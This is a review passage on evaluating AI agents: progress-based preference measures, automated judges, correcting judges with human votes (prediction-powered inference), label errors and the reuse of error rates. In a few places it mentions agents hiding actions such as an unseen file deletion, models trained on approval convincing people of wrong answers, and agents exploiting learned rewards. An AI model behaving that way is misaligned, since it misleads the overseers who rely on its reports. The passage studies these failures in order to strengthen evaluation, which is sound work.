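*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) compares two trajectories by how quickly each one made progress, instead of imitating a person's verdict. The method needs a record of progress between 0 and 1 after each step, such as the share of sub-goals the agent has reached. For each level of progress R, g(R) is the step at which the agent first reached that level, or infinity if it never did.

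Take two agents that both fail a task with four equal sub-goals:

| Progress | Agent A reaches it at | Agent B reaches it at |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | step 10 | step 20 |
| 50% | step 30 | step 35 |
| 75% | step 60 | step 55 |
| 100% | never | never |

Success rate calls this a tie, and so does final progress, since both agents stop at 75 percent. Diaz proposes three ways to break it:

- Lexicographic return looks at the highest level where the agents differ. That is 75 percent, and B got there first, so B wins.
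- Return-paired preference compares the agents at every level and weights each by its width. A is ahead at 25 and 50 percent and B at 75 percent, so the result is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25 in favour of A.
- Interval-paired preference compares how long each stage took. A was faster to the first sub-goal (10 steps against 20), but B was faster from the first to the second (15 against 20) and from the second to the third (20 against 30). The result is 0.25 in favour of B.

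To fit a Bradley–Terry model, Diaz converts each result on the −1 to 1 scale into a fraction of a win, so a preference of 0.25 for A counts as 0.625 of a win.

Across five families of benchmarks, comparing two agents on the same task by success rate produced a tie 74.9 percent of the time. Final progress produced ties in 49.7 percent of comparisons, and the three new measures in 34 to 35 percent. Fewer ties make a test more sensitive. On the same data, return-paired preference showed a statistically significant difference in 78 percent of pairs of models, compared with 58 percent for success rate. When Diaz split the tasks into two random halves, the rankings from the halves had a correlation of 0.85 for return-paired preference and 0.73 for success rate. As a check, Diaz also compared sets of runs by the same model as if they came from two models, and no measure showed a significant difference.

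Another test used agents whose true order was known. Diaz took a perfect program for simple simulated environments and made copies with more and more random errors. The three measures put 94 to 96 percent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 13 percent for success rate. The high scores are less impressive because these agents differed mainly in how directly they reached the goal, so any measure that rewards speed should do well. Dividing success by the number of steps got 92 percent right.

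Diaz's method assumes that faster is better, which Diaz acknowledges may not hold in every domain. Operator, the best agent in Xue and colleagues' test, took 2.6 times as many steps as a person needed on the tasks it completed, partly because it rechecked its work. Users of Computer Agent Arena showed little preference for the shorter attempt when both were correct. Diaz's measures probably break some ties where a person would see no difference worth reporting. Diaz did not compare the results with human preferences, which would be the obvious next experiment.

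The method also needs progress to be measurable. It would suit building an animal pen, where the sub-goals could be the fence, the gate and each animal. For a house in the style of a village, a developer could count walls and a roof as sub-goals, but the progress score would leave out style.

### Software that writes the evaluation

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for several plans for a task and keeps the milestones that appear in most of them. It then scores a run stage by stage, sends weak or unclear stages to a more expensive judge, and can stop a run that looks hopeless. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, this method separated the models' scores by 85 percent more than a single verdict on the whole run did.

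A wider spread doesn't show that a judge is more accurate. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the whole-run judge ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro last of four models, while DynSTEER ranked it second. At least one ranking is wrong, and it's impossible to tell which from the spread. Comparing both rankings with programmers' verdicts or the benchmark's own tests would be more informative.

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes EvalAgent, a system that writes the whole evaluation. It reads an agent's source code and records of its runs, plans what to measure, writes and runs the scoring code, and reports the results. Ordinary coding assistants did this badly, producing more than 12 metrics per agent, many of them about speed or message length. They sometimes planned a sensible judgment of quality but then wrote code that counted keywords.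 EvalAgent adds written instructions, code templates and current documentation for the software libraries it uses. This raised the share of evaluations that ran and gave meaningful results on the first attempt from 17.5 to 65 percent.

Three experts compared EvalAgent's evaluations with those of a coding assistant that also planned before writing code, and preferred EvalAgent's 79.5 percent of the time. An automated judge made the same comparisons. It agreed with the majority of experts on the overall winner in 39 of 40 cases, but on only 75 percent of the separate judgments about qualities such as the relevance of the metrics and the clarity of the plan. Disagreements about individual qualities can cancel out in an overall verdict. But because the experts preferred EvalAgent so often, a judge that always chose it would also have matched most of the overall winners.

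The experts rated the evaluations for relevance and code quality, but did not check whether the code correctly judged an agent of known quality. A clear, well-organised evaluation can still measure the wrong thing, as the CoastRunners score did. For hard-to-specify tasks, EvalAgent's code can also call a language model to assess quality, which raises the same questions as other automated judges.

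### When the human labels are wrong

All of these figures measure agreement with human labels, which can be wrong, so a better judge can score lower. Suppose people mislabel 10 of 100 runs. A perfect judge agrees with them on 90. Another judge makes 8 mistakes, all on runs that people also got wrong, perhaps because the same misleading screenshot fooled both, so it agrees with them on 98. A researcher who chose by agreement rate would pick this judge, which is 92 percent accurate, over the perfect one.

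People and automated judges could plausibly make the same mistakes. Developers train many models on human approval, and models trained that way have become better at convincing people of wrong answers. Both people and judges tend to believe an agent's account of its own work, and both may see only the screen when the important event happened in the background. If an agent deletes a file without showing it, the person and the judge will agree that the run was clean. Adding a second annotator raises the agreement rate between people, but neither annotator can see the deletion.

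Labels from code fail differently, by often counting successes as failures. Across the five benchmarks, programmatic checks missed 44 percent of the runs that Lù and colleagues' experts judged successful, so a study that used those checks as ground truth would have penalized a good judge for approving those runs. This affects part of the evidence for CRATE, whose AndroidWorld labels come from the benchmark's rules.

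When people re-examine only the cases where a judge and the label disagree, as they did with one judge's verdicts on OSWorld, the judge's score can rise but never fall. Finding mistakes that the judge and the label share also requires re-examining some cases where they agree, using better evidence than either had, such as the file system before and after the run. Planting known faults in otherwise good runs would also work, and would test both people and automated judges against answers that neither of them supplied.

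## Combining automated and human evaluation

An automated judge can compare thousands of trajectories overnight, but its mistakes may favour particular agents. Human votes cost about five dollars each in BASALT, and a close ranking needs hundreds of them. When Milani and colleagues released BEDD in 2023, they suggested using automated evaluation to give developers quick feedback while they build an agent and a first assessment of the result. A model trained on BEDD's 3,049 human comparisons could predict which of two agents people would prefer and so reduce the need for "laborious manual assessments". Milani and colleagues wrote that "the goal is not to replace human evaluations", and their rules require human judges for the final evaluation.

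They did not build the automated judge they proposed or estimate how much work it would save. They claimed that automation saves labour and that people remain necessary, and both claims can be checked against later research. A developer who relies on the judge alone saves nearly all the labour, but the saving only matters if the judge gives the same result that human votes would have given.

### Correcting the judge with a few human votes

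The main method for combining automated and human evaluation is prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) gives an accessible account. An automated judge votes on a large number of cases, and both people and the judge vote on a small random sample. The average gap between the human and judge votes on the sample is then used to correct the judge's average over the large number of cases.

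Suppose people would prefer agent A to agent B in 55 percent of all possible matches, and the judge would in 60 percent. The judge votes on 5,000 matches and picks A in 60 percent of them. People and the judge both vote on another 200. By luck, A did unusually well in those 200, so people pick A in 58 percent of them and the judge in 63 percent. The corrected estimate is

60% + (58% − 63%) = 55%

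Human votes alone would have given 58 percent, and the judge's votes alone 60 percent. The small sample shows how biased the judge is, and the large one corrects for the effect of chance on A's result in the small one.

Real results will not come out this neatly, so the developer needs to know how much error remains. Let Y be a person's vote on a match (1 for A, 0 for B) and f the judge's vote on the same match. With n matches in the human sample and N in the large set, the variance of the corrected estimate is

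Var(Y − f) / n + Var(f) / N

If people and the judge also agree on 85 percent of matches, the win rates of 55 and 60 percent determine the rest of this table:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pick A | 50% | 5% | 55% |
| People pick B | 10% | 35% | 45% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The calculation is then:

- Y − f is 1 in 5 percent of matches, −1 in 10 percent and 0 in the rest. Its average is −0.05 and its variance is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475.
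- The variance of the judge's votes is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
- With n = 200 and N = 5,000, the variance of the estimate is 0.1475/200 + 0.24/5,000 = 0.00079.
- The variance of a single human vote is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so people alone would need 0.2475/0.00079, or about 315 votes, for the same precision.

The corrected estimate from 200 human votes is therefore as precise as an estimate from 315 human votes alone. Its 95 percent interval has a margin of 5.5 points either way, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human votes alone. The judge's 5,000 votes alone would give a margin of only 1.4 points around 60 percent, but that interval would exclude the correct value.

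An agreement rate of 85 percent is optimistic but possible. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), human judges agreed with each other 88.4 percent of the time on whether phone agents had succeeded.

### When the judge's votes help

The plain correction can also make the estimate worse. It replaces the variance of the human votes with the variance of the difference between human and judge votes, which is larger if the two disagree often enough. In this example, the estimate gets worse when agreement falls below 75 percent, or 76 percent once the noise in the 5,000 automated votes is included.

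The threshold of roughly 75 percent applies when the two agents win about equally often. If people prefer A in 90 percent of matches, the variance of their votes is 0.09, and a judge with the same overall win rate must agree with them about 91 percent of the time to be of any use.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the judge's votes a weight λ:

estimate = (human average on n) + λ × (judge's average on N − judge's average on n)

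A weight of 1 gives the plain correction and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for estimating an average is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f))

The covariance, which measures how closely the two sets of votes move together, is 0.50 − 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.17 in the example. This gives λ = 0.17 / (1.04 × 0.24) = 0.68, and the 200 human votes become worth 376. The table repeats the calculation for other agreement rates, keeping the win rates at 55 and 60 percent:

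| Agreement with people | Worth of 200 human votes, plain correction | Worth of 200 human votes, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 161 | 234 |
| 75% | 193 | 261 |
| 80% | 239 | 303 |
| 85% | 315 | 376 |
| 90% | 462 | 520 |
| 95% | 867 | 924 |

With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than human votes alone. But the developer has to estimate the weight from the human sample, so the guarantee holds only for large samples. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, weighting helps only if the correlation between the judge's and the human votes exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.07 for 200 human votes and 0.24 for 20. The correlation in the example is 0.70, so weighting would help even with a small sample, but with only 20 human votes, a poor judge could make the estimate less precise.

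The method also requires that the human votes come from a random sample of the matches the developer cares about, and that the judge was not trained on those votes. Song and colleagues call breaking the second requirement "double-dipping". For example, a developer who trains a judge on all 3,049 BEDD comparisons cannot also use them to measure its errors, because the judge will appear more accurate on them than on new videos. The standard solution is to train on part of the votes, measure errors on the rest, and rotate the parts until every vote has been used once to measure errors.

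Leaderboards deliberately break the random-sampling rule when they show promising agents more often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to Bradley–Terry rankings built from such data. It uses the same kind of weighting as Agent Arena, dividing each human vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would have chosen that match. In a simulation that mostly showed the five leading models, at least one of the 45 score differences fell outside its 90 percent interval in practically every run without this weighting. With it, the intervals contained the true difference at least 88 percent of the time.

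The 5,000 automated votes also cost money, because each needs a new match. Running two agents once cost about 74 cents on Computer Agent Arena, so 5,000 matches would cost $3,700. The 176 human votes they replace would cost about $860 even at BASALT's prices. The method makes sense when the trajectories already exist, as they often do during development, or when a person needs much longer than five minutes to judge one. The 2022 BASALT benchmark, with its 11 test worlds per task, would gain little from the method.

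### What studies have saved so far

The largest reported time savings come from evaluations that rely on the automated verdict. *AutoEval* (2025) describes robots that run their own tests, using software to detect success and reset the scene. This cut human evaluators' time by more than 99 percent, but the results did not perfectly match human-run tests because the detection and resets sometimes failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites an automated judge that examines an agent's whole trajectory and output. It cut one evaluation from 86 hours to 2 and agreed with experts about 90 percent of the time.

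The savings are much smaller when researchers correct the automated verdicts. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used a physics simulator in place of a judge. They ran a small number of real trials, repeated each one in simulation to measure the simulator's error, and added many more simulated trials. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent. In one case they report, the simulator differed too much from reality to help.

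Sargent and colleagues tested their method on ten language models' replies to real prompts, using 10,000 votes from a reward model in place of human votes. Adding judges' votes on 30,000 other prompts narrowed the intervals by 19 percent, about as much as collecting 50 percent more human votes would. In a separate simulation of a platform that tried to avoid running expensive models, a perfect judge cut the cost of running models by 52.6 percent without losing precision. A judge that was an even mix of perfect and worthless cut it by 14.3 percent, and a worthless judge cut it by 0.2 percent.

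Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found that the automated judge helped least in testing whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one, which is the comparison developers make most often. With 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the interval by only 5 percent, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would.

| Study | What it evaluated | Saving | Corrected against real or human results? |
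|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoEval* | Robot policies | Over 99% of evaluators' time | No |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | Work by agents | About 97% of cost | No |
| Badithela and colleagues | Robot policies | 20–25% of real trials | Yes |
| Sargent and colleagues | Chatbot replies, simulated votes | About a third of votes | Yes |
| Li | Versions of a coding agent | About a tenth of labels | Yes |

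Li explains why comparing versions is so hard. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so few tasks show any difference for the judge to detect. If the judge's errors are equally common for both versions and their success rates are similar,

gain for the difference = gain for one success rate × (1 − r) / (1 − r_ε)

Here r is the correlation between the two versions' results across tasks, and r_ε is the correlation between the judge's errors on the two versions. Suppose the judge makes each human label as informative as two when estimating one version's success rate, a gain of 100 percent. If r is 0.7 and r_ε is 0, the gain when estimating the difference between the two versions' success rates is only 30 percent.

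The formula is for pass-or-fail labels on each version. In a side-by-side evaluation, an automated judge that compares both trajectories might do better by detecting differences between two successes, but none of these studies of agents or robots tested that. Automation saves labour, as Milani and colleagues expected, but published evidence supports a saving of a tenth to a third when the answer has to remain the one people would give.

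### Judges on new agents

Developers would like to measure a judge's errors once and reuse the figures for every later version of an agent. Li tested whether this works on 35 public versions of a simple coding agent, mostly built on different models. Each version attempted the same 250 software problems, and the software's own tests decided whether a fix worked. Three judges read the fixes without seeing the test results.

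Li tested three judges on 20 pairs of agent versions. In 32 of the 60 cases, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight cases, Li could confirm an improvement with the judge's votes but not with the tests. The judges also approved more failed fixes from stronger agents than from weaker ones, probably because a stronger agent's failed fixes look more like good ones. The same pattern appeared in eight versions of a second coding agent.

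The tests can reject good fixes, which weakens this part of the evidence. Some of the "failures" that judges approved may have been fixes a programmer would accept, and Li had not yet had people review them. Judges can also be too strict. In a customer service example, one judge reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that had no effect on the benchmark's score.

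Reusing old error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. The standard correction is

corrected rate = (judged rate − share of failures approved) / (share of successes approved − share of failures approved)

Suppose that a judge approves 90 percent of successes from both versions, but 30 percent of the old version's failures and 40 percent of the new one's:

| | Old version | New version |
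|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 55% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 60% | 67.5% |
| After correction with the old version's error rates | 50% | 62.5% |

The new version's real lead is 5 points. The judge's estimate is 7.5, and the correction raises it to 12.5 because it divides the whole estimate, including the new error, by 0.6. In Li's data, reusing the old version's error rates raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The size of that increase is uncertain because the ratio of the two errors was undefined in about a quarter of Li's resamplings.

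Judges also seem to miss more successes in longer runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of the AgentRewardBench data in which three judges recognised 84 to 88 percent of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest third. The paper does not repeat the analysis, and long runs may differ from short ones in other ways. Still, such judges would underrate an agent that tends to have longer runs.

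They then simulated a leaderboard of four agents whose runs differed in this way. When they corrected every agent with the same error rates, the result was off by up to 24.5 points and the ranking was wrong in all 250 attempts. When people checked a random sample of each agent's runs, the largest bias was under 0.3 points. In a related test, checking 12 percent of the runs kept the average error at about 2 points. The benchmark is partly artificial, but the results suggest that evaluators should keep sampling human verdicts on the agents under evaluation.

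### Judges as training targets

A judge's errors matter more if the agent trains against them. A judge can also agree with its labels without helping the agent improve. The BASALT team NotYourRL had a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time, but the agent did not visibly improve. However, the labels came from fixed rules, not from people. The rules ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above those of a player acting at random, and later clips in an attempt above earlier ones.

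Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. That seems likely, because a model can satisfy these rules by recognising smooth, human-looking movement without learning what a waterfall is. They expected real human votes to work better, but nobody tested this. The case is a reason to be cautious about agreement rates measured on easy pairs, not evidence that the agent exploited the reward model.

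The evidence for exploitation comes mostly from language models. Li cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a model trained against a fixed learned reward kept scoring higher while its true reward eventually fell. Similarly, in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on approval made people accept more wrong answers. For agents acting in an environment, the clearest example is still the simulated robot hand that only appeared to hold its object. These cases show that exploitation can happen, but not how quickly an agent trained against one of today's judges would begin to exploit it.

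Milani and colleagues' benchmark offers one way to find out. They included the diamond-shovel task, which has a known score, partly to help researchers develop reward models. A researcher could train an agent to maximize a learned judge's score on that task and see when it diverges from the game score.

Choosing an automated judge's favourite among 50 versions of an agent tends to select a version that the judge overrates. If all 50 are equally good, and the judge's bias varies between versions with a standard deviation of 3 points, the judge will overrate the chosen version by nearly 7 points on average. The developer can't reliably detect this from human votes collected before the selection, because most of them concern other versions. Detecting it reliably takes a fresh sample of human votes on the chosen version.

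### Could people drop out altogether?

The best argument for removing people from evaluation is that they overlook errors in long runs, disagree with each other, and judge only what they can see. An automated judge that reads every log might already be more accurate than a hurried person, and human labels would then only add noise to its verdicts.

Some results also suggest that automated evaluation can closely match real-world results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluates six robot policies without a robot. A video model generates a video of the predicted outcome from the starting image and the policy's actions, and GPT-5 judges whether the policy succeeded. Across 90 sessions per policy, the estimated success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones and gave almost the same ranking of the policies.

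Sargent and colleagues show that if an automated judge reproduces every human vote exactly, the human votes cancel out of their formula. The ranking then stays valid even as the share of human votes falls to zero.

The argument largely succeeds for tasks with a checkable outcome, such as whether a robot moved a cup or an agent booked a flight. Once researchers have tested a good sensor or a database query against reality, people don't need to vote on each attempt. But the robot study still needed real tests to establish the 0.983, and six policies is a small sample. Both the video model and the judge could be wrong about a seventh policy that failed in a new way, so occasional real trials would still be sensible.

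The argument is much weaker for a task like building a house in the style of a village, where the standard is what people accept. Two automated judges may agree because they share a different standard. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) had automated judges rate how agents handled neuroscience data. Without a reference solution, the judges' ratings correlated at only about 0.25 with a human expert's, compared with 0.607 between two experts. When the judges received a reference solution, one of them agreed most closely with the other judge, at 0.726.

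Sargent and colleagues also prove a limit for imperfect judges. Individual human votes are noisy, so no judge can predict each one. If the share of human votes that goes to a pair of agents shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved method can estimate people's preference between those two at the usual rate, at which quadrupling the votes halves the error. The estimate can still improve, but more slowly. The theorem also assumes that human preference is the thing to measure, which someone who trusts the judge over people would dispute.

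That dispute is hard to settle in general, but a developer can test it in a particular case by showing experts the judge's evidence. If they usually change their minds, the original human labels were probably wrong; if they usually don't, the judge is applying a standard that people reject. This test requires people to review a sample of cases, so Milani and colleagues were right that people remain necessary for tasks like theirs. However, their rule that human judges must conduct the final evaluation is stricter than it needs to be. An evaluation can use mostly automated votes and still rest on human judgment if fresh human votes on the same agents are used to correct the automated ones.

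### A working procedure

During development, code can do every check that can be automated, and a judge can compare each new version with the last. In BASALT's animal pen task, for example, code would confirm that the pen has a gate and two animals of one kind, and the judge would assess its location and tidiness. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends extra sensors for conditions that a judge can't observe. For software agents, the equivalent is to record commands and file changes.

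Some tests of an automated judge need no human votes. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes a correct trajectory, damages a copy, and asks the judge which is better. The damaged copy may contain useless steps, a call to a nonexistent tool, or a wrong value passed to a real tool. A judge that prefers the padded copy or misses the invented tool is not ready to use. These tests catch only crude faults, and passing them does not mean that the judge shares human preferences on matters of taste, such as which house looks better.

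Before a release or a published ranking, people should vote on a random sample of the matches that the judge has already voted on. The sample has to include matches where the judge was confident, because the developer would otherwise never find the judge's confident errors. People should vote before seeing the judge's verdict, so that it can't influence them.

If people check only the uncertain cases, a correction based on those checks would be wrong for the rest. A developer can still have people check some kinds of run more often than others if the probability of checking each kind is known in advance. Suppose there are 800 short runs and 200 long ones, and people check 10 percent of the short runs and half of the long ones. Each of the 80 checked short runs then counts ten times and each of the 100 checked long runs counts twice, which restores the original proportions. Without these weights,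 long runs would account for 56 percent of the estimate instead of 20 percent.

This kind of targeting may not be worth the trouble. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, a uniform random sample had a variance only 7.7 percent higher than the best possible allocation. A two-stage plan that used a pilot sample to allocate the remaining runs was no better than uniform sampling at 20,000 runs, and needed 500,000 to get within 2 percent of the best allocation. Uniform sampling is a good default, with extra checks reserved for rare cases that could do serious damage.

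The developer should also fix the number of human votes in advance. Ameur and colleagues simulated an evaluator who recalculated an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval after each of 3,000 runs. The intervals contained the true success rate at every check in only 53.5 percent of simulations, so an evaluator who stops as soon as the result looks decisive will often be wrong. Their alternative, an interval designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5 percent of simulations but was wider.

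How much new human work a change requires depends on what changed:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent | Collect a new random sample of human votes on its trajectories |
| The judge's model or instructions | Run the new judge on trajectories that people have already labelled |
| The kind of task or the typical length of a run | Collect human votes on the new tasks or longer runs |
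| Nothing known | Run the judge again on a fixed set of labelled trajectories from time to time |

Changing the judge takes little work because the human votes on current agents stay valid, provided nobody used them to train or tune the new judge. A fixed set of comparisons can show whether a judge has changed, for instance after its provider updated the model. As Li points out, the set cannot show whether the judge makes new mistakes on a new agent, because it contains none of that agent's work.
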